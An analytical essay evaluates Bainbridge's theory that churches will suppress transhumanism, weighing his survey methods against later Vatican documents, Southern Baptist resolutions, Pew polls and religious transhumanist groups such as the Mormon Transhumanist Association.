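Transhumanists among the respondents could account for the whole gap between doubters and believers, even if other doubters were no keener on uploading than believers were. About 190 respondents had some doubt about God, and 28 percent of them, or 53 people, approved of scanning a mind into a computer. Suppose that 90 of the 190 were transhumanists and that the other 100 approved at the same rate as firm believers, 10 percent. Then 43 of the 90 transhumanists, just under half, must have approved. That is quite possible, because 78 percent of the members in the surveys Hughes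 reports would consider uploading if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person. This rough calculation doesn't show that transhumanists did produce the gap, but Bainbridge could have settled the question by reporting the answers from TransVision separately.

In *Religious Opposition to Cloning* (2003), Bainbridge defended non-random samples because they can show how two attitudes are related even when they give inaccurate estimates of how common each one is. He added that this depends on how far the selection of respondents was connected to the attitudes under study. His later survey had this problem because he chose respondents for those attitudes.

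Bainbridge grouped people who believed in God with some doubts together with atheists, which probably weakened his case by narrowing the gap between that group and firm believers. Hughes reports that about a third of atheists and agnostics supported mind scanning and uploading, compared with 10 to 20 percent of firm believers. He still thought the differences were "not dramatic".

The comparisons also consider no factor besides religion, a fault that critics found in Bainbridge's work on atheism too. One obvious omission is trust in science, which divided his respondents at least as sharply as belief in God did. Evans (2014), in *Faith in Science in Global Perspective*, cites the essay's remark about putting religion out of business as the view of an influential proponent of transhumanism, then adds another reason for religious opposition. American research has found that Protestant fundamentalists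 know as much about science as non-religious people do, but oppose the social and moral influence of scientists. Someone who objects to that influence could reject cryonics without seeing it as a rival to heaven. Bainbridge had asked about both God and science, so he could have compared believers and doubters who had the same confidence in scientists.

Bainbridge conceded much of this. He called the study a pilot and said any one study could offer only limited confirmation. He recommended a larger survey that would measure religion better and also cover education, personality and general attitudes to science. He thought religion was probably a powerful influence on people's attitudes, though not the only one.

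Even a better sample would not fully test Bainbridge's prediction that churches will try to suppress transhumanism, because a student can call cryonics a bad idea without trying to suppress it. The question about a law against cloning comes closest, because it measures support for a state ban.

### The larger survey on cloning

Bainbridge had asked the same question in Survey2001, an online questionnaire sponsored by the National Geographic Society and the National Science Foundation. The 3,909 adults it reached were probably richer, better educated and more aware of science than the average person, but Bainbridge had not recruited them at a transhumanist conference.

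Opposition to human cloning was still higher among religious people. Among those who never went to religious services, 46 percent wanted a law against it, compared with 79 percent of those who went several times a week. Support for research on human cloning was 38 percent in the first group and 11 percent in the second. Bainbridge described the 33-point gap on the law as "attributable to religion", which goes too far without controls for other factors. In his data, people who favoured cloning research also tended to favour nanotechnology, space exploration and nuclear power, so some of the gap may reflect a general liking for technology.

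The difference looks smaller still in a 2001 ABC poll that Bainbridge cites, which used a random sample. In that poll, 95 percent of evangelical Protestants and 77 percent of non-religious people thought human cloning should be illegal. The gap is 18 points, compared with 33 in Survey2001 and 43 in the pilot. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the three surveys grouped people differently and the ABC poll worded its question differently from the other two. But they suggest that the pilot exaggerated a real difference, and that a ban on cloning could have passed in the United States without help from the churches.

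Bainbridge argued that a person might reasonably want cloning banned while it was likely to produce deformed children, but still support research to make it safer. Since very religious people opposed the research as well, he concluded that they rejected cloning however good the technique became. But he also quoted respondents who linked cloning with abortion. People who think an embryo is a child have a reason to oppose the research itself that has nothing to do with who controls the promise of eternal life.

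Bainbridge's treatment of nature also risks making his theory almost impossible to disprove. Many respondents said that cloning was unnatural or would interfere with evolution, and he discusses much of this under "figurative religion", in which God and nature serve as metaphors. Some respondents did mention God and nature together. But if an appeal to nature counts as religion, almost any opposition to a new technology can count as religious.

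In this article, Bainbridge gave a different motive for religious opposition. He argued that religious people have more children and that cloning threatens this advantage, so in opposing it religion "may be fighting for its life". He also defended cloning. Some computer programs evolve solutions to problems by copying and recombining strings of instructions, and he inferred from them that human evolution would go best if roughly half of all births were clones, which is a very large conclusion to draw from software. He ended by predicting a long conflict between secular supporters of cloning and religious opponents, with a real possibility of violence if strict bans spread around the world.

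### What believers wrote

The percentages cannot show whether believers see these technologies as competition. The comments in the 2005 essay are better evidence, although Bainbridge chose which ones to print and does not say how common each objection was.

Some comments fit Bainbridge's theory well because they came from people who thought they already had a solution to death and did not want another. One respondent accepted recording experiences for education but not for immortality, which "is only done by accepting Jesus". Others said that only God could give eternal life.

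Many of the other objections were about God's authority. Respondents wrote that God decides when people die, and that freezing a body or scanning a brain amounts to "playing God". One thought that if God had wanted people to live on other planets, he would have put them there. Another saw the attempt to win eternal life without God as a form of pride.

A third group of comments is a bigger problem for the theory, because these respondents thought the technology would not work. They said a computer might hold someone's personality but not the soul. One called the traveller reconstituted on another planet a copy and doubted that it would really be her. An atheist could raise the same doubt without mentioning a soul. People who believe that uploading produces only a copy have no reason to fear it as a substitute for heaven, though they may still think it wrong.

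### Replies from the same volume

Campbell and Walker (2005), who edited the special issue, answer Bainbridge in their introduction, *Religion and Transhumanism*. They accept that many religious leaders may condemn transhumanism, as he predicts. Bainbridge had called the church the last absolute monarchy, but Campbell and Walker doubt that condemnation will decide what believers do, because leaders have no "absolute dominion" over their followers.

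Bainbridge's own survey supports the editors on this point. Although 56 percent of respondents had no doubt that God exists, only 25 percent had a great deal of confidence in the people who run organised religion, so fewer than half of the firm believers can have had that much confidence in them. But religious leaders can lobby for a law even if they cannot command their followers, and most of the public already agreed with them on cloning.

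Campbell and Walker also question Bainbridge's suggestion that improving human nature implies a criticism of God's work. They say that some believers see it that way, but it is not clear that believers must. Walker offers an alternative based on the idea that people are God's children. Parents expect their children to grow up, become more like them and take charge of their own development, and a believer could regard enhancement as part of growing up. Walker leaves open which religions could accept this. The argument shows that a person can consistently be both religious and transhumanist, which answers the claim that the two must conflict, but it is not evidence of how many believers will find it attractive.

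The editors, Campbell and Walker, also describe a source of hostility that Bainbridge leaves out. At a 2004 conference in Toronto on transhumanism and faith, several transhumanists discussed how to manipulate religious people into overcoming their ignorance and joining the movement. The editors found this embarrassing and said that similar remarks appeared on transhumanist email lists. A believer who heard such remarks might come to dislike transhumanists without feeling any threat to a monopoly.

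In *Transcending the Animal*, the philosopher Hopkins (2005) argues that religious people and transhumanists are both dissatisfied with the idea that humans are only clever, mortal animals. Both want to transcend that condition, and they disagree most about the method. Religions rely on faith, obedience and practices such as meditation, while transhumanists want to rebuild the body and brain. Many believers will regard this rebuilding as pride, the sin of the people who built the Tower of Babel. The respondent who complained about pride fits this account better than Bainbridge's, in which churches are protecting their position.

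Hopkins points out that religions also disagree with one another mainly about method. Rival religions often live under the same laws without trying to ban each other, so such a disagreement need not end in suppression. But he expects religious people to be among the most vocal in demanding that governments criminalize enhancement, and he thinks bans could create an underground market and drive transhumanists to meet in secret. He reaches much the same forecast as Bainbridge without assuming that churches act to protect a monopoly.

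The two accounts differ about who will oppose enhancement. Hopkins thinks this depends largely on whether people believe nature shows how things ought to be. Atheist environmentalists may therefore join Catholics in opposing enhancement, while liberal Protestants and Buddhists may be more willing to accept it. Contrary to his expectation, only 24 percent of the Buddhists in Survey2001 supported cloning research, a slightly smaller share than among Protestants or Catholics. The survey included only 88 Buddhists, but the result is also hard for Bainbridge to explain, because most of them presumably lived in countries where Buddhism has no monopoly to defend.

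## What churches and religious transhumanists did next

Two decades ago, Bainbridge predicted that churches would condemn transhumanism and try to suppress it. In 2025 and 2026, the Vatican published three documents that discuss transhumanism. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has passed resolutions on several related subjects, including AI and fertility treatment.

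### What the Vatican condemns

In 2025, the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that Pope Francis approved. In a footnote, they object that transhumanists treat the body "more as an obstacle than as an integral part" of a person's identity, but affirm that the Church supports "genuine scientific progress". A later passage, about AI rather than transhumanism, is closer to Bainbridge's subject. There they warn that people who have lost touch with God may look to AI for a fulfilment that only God can give, and they call putting a human artifact in God's place idolatry.

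The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican on doctrine, gave a much fuller judgment in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* in March 2026. Its members approved the text unanimously, and its president, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, authorised publication with Pope Leo XIV's approval. The theologians define transhumanism much as its supporters do, then call its hope of immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant".

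The commission objects that transhumanists start from resentment of human life as it is, particularly the body. Their ideal of perfection could make ordinary people seem superfluous, and the commission regards the voices of disabled people as a radical challenge to that way of thinking. It also warns that enhancement could split humanity into a superior group and a primitive one, and that nobody has explained who would decide where each person belongs. It adds that transhumanists tend to dismiss religion as fatalistic and an obstacle to research, and that their dreams may draw money and energy away from people who are suffering now. An atheist could accept most of these objections, and all of them can be explained without appealing to a religious monopoly.

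The commission also welcomes better diagnosis, prevention and treatment. It does not rule out enhancement but asks how far it may go. It regards the desire to go beyond oneself as part of human nature. Dante coined the verb *transumanar*, to pass beyond the human, for what happens to a soul in heaven. The commission uses it for a union with God that comes through grace, not technique. In 2005, Hopkins had expected this kind of disagreement, in which both sides want transcendence but dispute the method.

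Bainbridge could find his best evidence in what the commission writes about religion online. It worries that the internet is becoming a "giant 'religious market'" in which people choose whatever suits them, that believers who trust search engines no longer need human intermediaries, and that a "virtual God" could replace the living one. In Bainbridge's theory priests are the intermediaries, so these worries sound like an established firm's objections to new competition.

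But the commission does not think transhumanism can provide what the Church promises. It holds that the soul gives people a transcendence that transhumanists "can neither achieve nor surpass", and it describes eternal life as the resurrection of the body and a share in the life of God. Bainbridge could answer that any monopolist will call a rival's product a fake. Still, his argument depends on believers wanting roughly what cryonics companies sell, and these theologians describe something else. They may not speak for ordinary Catholics, who might be satisfied with another two hundred years of life.

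Two months later Leo addressed the subject in an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of an earlier Pope Leo's encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) treats transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives that underlie the promises of AI, and contrasts them with an "authentic 'more than human'" that comes from grace. According to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo insists that the Church is not against technological progress, and he wants AI "disarmed", which includes freeing it from "monopolistic control". He thus accuses the owners of technology of monopoly, as Bainbridge had accused the Church.

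Leo presented the encyclical at the Vatican with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as a guest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pictured Olah greeting Leo. Olah's presence suggests that the church is willing to talk to AI developers, but Anthropic is not a transhumanist organisation, so the meeting is weak evidence of how the Vatican would treat one.

Bainbridge correctly predicted that a major church would condemn transhumanism, but he was less accurate about its reasons. The Vatican's objections mainly concern the body, equality and pride, and to a lesser extent competition for believers.

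### Disapproval and the law

To suppress transhumanism, a church would have to go beyond disapproval and discipline its members, lobby for a ban or use some other power to stop people. In its discussion of transhumanism, the theological commission asks for careful judgment and proposes no law against cryonics or mind uploading.

The Southern Baptists show the difference between a church that disapproves of something and one that wants the state to act. In 2023 their delegates adopted a resolution on AI, probably the first by a major denomination, according to the Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. They declared that "God alone has the power to create life" and urged "the utmost care and discernment", but they also saw "unprecedented opportunities for advancement" in new technologies. The next year they adopted a resolution opposing in vitro fertilisation.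 It was a nonbinding statement of belief, according to Catholic News Agency's *Southern Baptist Convention approves resolution opposing IVF*, and it asked Christian couples to think about the ethics of assisted reproduction.

None of the eleven texts in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) mentions transhumanism or human enhancement. One accepts digital tools as aids to ministry but says that they cannot replace pastors or the physical congregation, and that nobody should perform baptisms virtually. Bainbridge's theory would lead us to expect a church to defend its role against technology in this way, although the Baptists are making rules only for themselves.

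They do call on federal, state and local governments to resist attempts to legalise or expand assisted suicide, which was legal in at least thirteen states by then. A church guarding its exclusive offer of heaven would have no obvious reason to oppose assisted suicide, which doesn't compete with that offer. The belief that God decides when people die explains the campaign much better, and it also explains why one of Bainbridge's respondents objected to freezing the dying.

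People who hold that belief need not oppose longer lives. The text published as the Southern Baptist Convention's *On Assisted Suicide and the Sanctity of Life* (2026) adds that anyone who dies "outside of Christ" immediately enters eternal misery. On that view, an extra century of life would give unbelievers more time to convert, so a Baptist could reasonably favour it.

Cloning is the strongest case for Bainbridge because a church did try to have it banned. The Holy See campaigned at the United Nations for a prohibition on all human cloning, including cloning for research, and in March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration along those lines. But the campaign fits Catholic teaching about embryos better than it fits the fear of a rival heaven.

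Some of the best-known opponents of enhancement have made a secular case. When *Foreign Policy* asked writers in 2004 to name the world's most dangerous idea, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. He argued that equal rights depend on a shared human nature, and that enhanced people might claim more rights than the rest. The theological commission had a very similar worry about a divided humanity. Fukuyama also wanted governments to regulate biotechnology, and he sat on the President's Council on Bioethics, which in 2002 recommended a ban on cloning to produce children. If the United States had banned enhancement in those years, it would have been hard to tell how much the churches had contributed.

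Cryonics would be a fairer test because it offers the prospect of life after death, as churches do, and companies have sold it openly in the United States for decades. In 2016 an English judge ruled in favour of a dying 14-year-old girl who wanted to be frozen. The case arose from a disagreement between her parents, not from a church's objections.

Bainbridge could still be right despite this. He predicted how churches would react to technology that could deliver immortality, and nobody has yet revived a frozen person or uploaded a mind. Churches may be ignoring cryonics because they expect it to fail. But on that defence, his prediction can't be tested until the technology works, and in 2005 he thought the conflict was close.

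### What believers tell pollsters

In March 2016, the Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of 4,726 American adults about gene editing to protect babies from disease, brain chips to improve thinking and synthetic blood to increase strength. About six in ten or more of the highly religious respondents thought each would be meddling with nature. Those with low religious commitment were more inclined to see them as another way humans try to better themselves. This supports the direction of Bainbridge's pilot survey, and Pew did not recruit transhumanists into its sample as he had.

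The Pew survey gives less support to Bainbridge's explanation. Gene editing that makes babies healthier doesn't compete with the promise of eternal life, so a church protecting its monopoly on that promise should have little against it. The worry also extended well beyond the devout. Among all respondents, 68 percent were at least somewhat worried about gene editing, 69 percent about brain chips and 63 percent about synthetic blood. When Pew asked 10,260 adults about brain chips in November 2021, 13 percent thought their widespread use would be good for society and 56 percent thought it would be bad.

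A 2013 Pew survey came closer to what religion promises. It asked 2,012 adults about treatments that would let the average person live to at least 120, and 56 percent said they would not want them, while 38 percent said they would. Bainbridge's theory assumes that everyone wishes not to die, but most of these Americans turned down several extra decades. Some may have been imagining decades of frailty. None of the three surveys asked about uploading or cryonics, the topics on which the theory predicts the sharpest division.

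### Believers who want both

By 2017 Bainbridge was describing transhumanism as an online network of quasi-religions with thousands of members. He considered it the most respectable and influential movement advocating a science-based replacement for traditional religions. He also included the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members think their religion already calls for using advanced technology to transcend the human condition. They are an odd group to include in a movement to replace traditional religion, because they are trying to do what they think their own religion asks of them.

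The Mormon Transhumanist Association dates from 2006. According to Lemasters (2024), in *Religious Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, its members live mainly around Provo in Utah, the San Francisco Bay Area and Seattle. Mormon teaching suits them unusually well because the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches that people can progress towards becoming like God, and that spirit and matter are forms of the same substance. A Mormon transhumanist can therefore regard life extension as part of that progress. Some members also accept that God may be a very advanced programmer.

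These members accept Bainbridge's premise that technology could deliver what religion has promised, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They believe that if technology succeeded, it would show that the promise was sound and that people were meant to help fulfill it. The Latter-day Saints' strong central hierarchy makes them a good test of whether a church will suppress such ideas. Lemasters reports that many members of the association have left the church but that it is not unusual to belong to both, so the hierarchy evidently has not made it impossible to be both a Mormon and a transhumanist.

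The Christian Transhumanist Association makes a similar case for other Christians. Its members affirm that God's mission includes the renewal of creation, humanity included, and they see science and technology as part of that work. They have to do more to justify their position now that the largest Christian church has called transhumanism arrogant.

Terasem and the Turing Church are closer to what Bainbridge had hoped for with the Cosmic Order. Terasem, founded by Martine Rothblatt, calls itself a "transreligion" and compares itself to a forest and other faiths to the trees in it. Its followers store records of their lives in the hope that software will one day revive them, which is personality capture under another name. Giulio Prisco's Turing Church is named after the Church–Turing thesis, a claim about what machines can compute, though Bainbridge places it in physics. Prisco hopes that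 science in the distant future will be able to resurrect the dead.

Even Terasem invites people to keep their existing religion. Rothblatt and Prisco may be tolerant, or they may have noticed that few people will leave a church for an online religion. Either way, the founders of new transhumanist faiths have been less eager than Bainbridge to displace the old ones.

Hughes had argued in 2007 that most religions could accommodate transhumanist aims. In the surveys he reported, 24 percent called themselves religious or spiritual. If they were typical of the World Transhumanist Association's roughly 3,000 members, there were about 700 such transhumanists before the Mormon association existed, which is enough to show that people can combine the two. About three quarters did not describe themselves that way, although most people in the world have a religion. Hughes had a good case that the doctrines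 are compatible, but his figures suggest that few religious people are transhumanists and few transhumanists are religious.

### Will religious transhumanism grow?

Lemasters approaches these groups with a model that Stark published in 1996 to explain why some new religions succeed. Stark's conditions include a charismatic leader, a high birth rate, and volunteers who teach the young and win converts. He also thought that a religion does better if its doctrines cannot be tested. Lemasters argues that this model fits the Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses and Seventh-day Adventists but not the Mormon Transhumanist Association, and proposes four other conditions for religious transhumanists:

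- The group's beliefs should be consistent with the dominant religion, so that members don't have to break with family and friends.
- It should claim a close relationship with science and emphasise the right technology at the right time. Cryonics, Lemasters notes, never caught on with the public.
- It should promise something that neither religion nor technology could offer alone.
- It should draw converts from a similar established group whose members have become dissatisfied, as some Latter-day Saints are with their church's positions on gender and its own history.

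Lemasters does not discuss Bainbridge, but the first condition conflicts with Bainbridge's view. Lemasters expects transhumanists to do best where they can borrow a church's beliefs and social ties, while Bainbridge expected them to gain from the decline of the churches and to face hostility from them. In 2009 Bainbridge called for aggressive new religions. The last condition is closer to his view, since he also thought that new religions recruit people whom the old ones have failed.

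Stark's model has probably not failed here. Lemasters concedes that the association has few members and puts little emphasis on recruiting. As Stark would have predicted, a group without an army of volunteers has stayed small. Lemasters calls the new model speculative and admits that it is too early to say whether the association will succeed. Lemasters also presents the four conditions first as sufficient for success, then later as necessary but not sufficient. The conditions are best read as hypotheses to test on several groups, including some that have failed. The Order of Cosmic Engineers, which cut itself off from faith and then stalled, would be a good place to start.

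The point about testable doctrines is more serious for religious transhumanists. In Bainbridge's own theory, a compensator lasts because nobody can check it. Mormon transhumanists present their beliefs as consistent with empirical science and open to revision, which is honest but exposes them to the problem that Stark and Bainbridge saw in magic. If life extension stalls for fifty years, members will know that it has stalled. Unlike a purely secular group, however, they can fall back on the older religious promise.

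Other scholars still disagree about whether transhumanism as a whole is a religion. The intellectual historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson calls it a secular faith and a new religious movement, because it has its own accounts of salvation and the end of the world. Boris Rähme answers that most transhumanists do not invoke anything supernatural, so "ideology" is the better word. Bainbridge's term, "quasi-religions", falls between the two. The choice of term affects his prediction. He claimed that churches would turn against a technology, but if transhumanism is a religion, they would be condemning a rival, which is ordinary for a church.

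A more recent approach focuses on experience rather than doctrine, drawing on the philosopher and psychologist William James. In 1902 James identified four marks of a mystical experience: it is hard to put into words, it seems to reveal some truth, it soon passes, and the person feels taken over by something larger. Scholars can ask whether transhumanists have such experiences and, as James would have, judge them by their effects on people's lives. The anthropologist Jon Bialecki records a Mormon transhumanist who had complications in childbirth and came to love the machines around her. "The machines brought my son life," she said.

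Her gratitude may have been religious, but many patients with no religion feel grateful to a hospital. Her case is striking in light of Bainbridge's theory because she had received the reward itself, not a promise of it, and took it as a reason for more religion. He expected that people who got from technology what they had once prayed for would have less use for religion.
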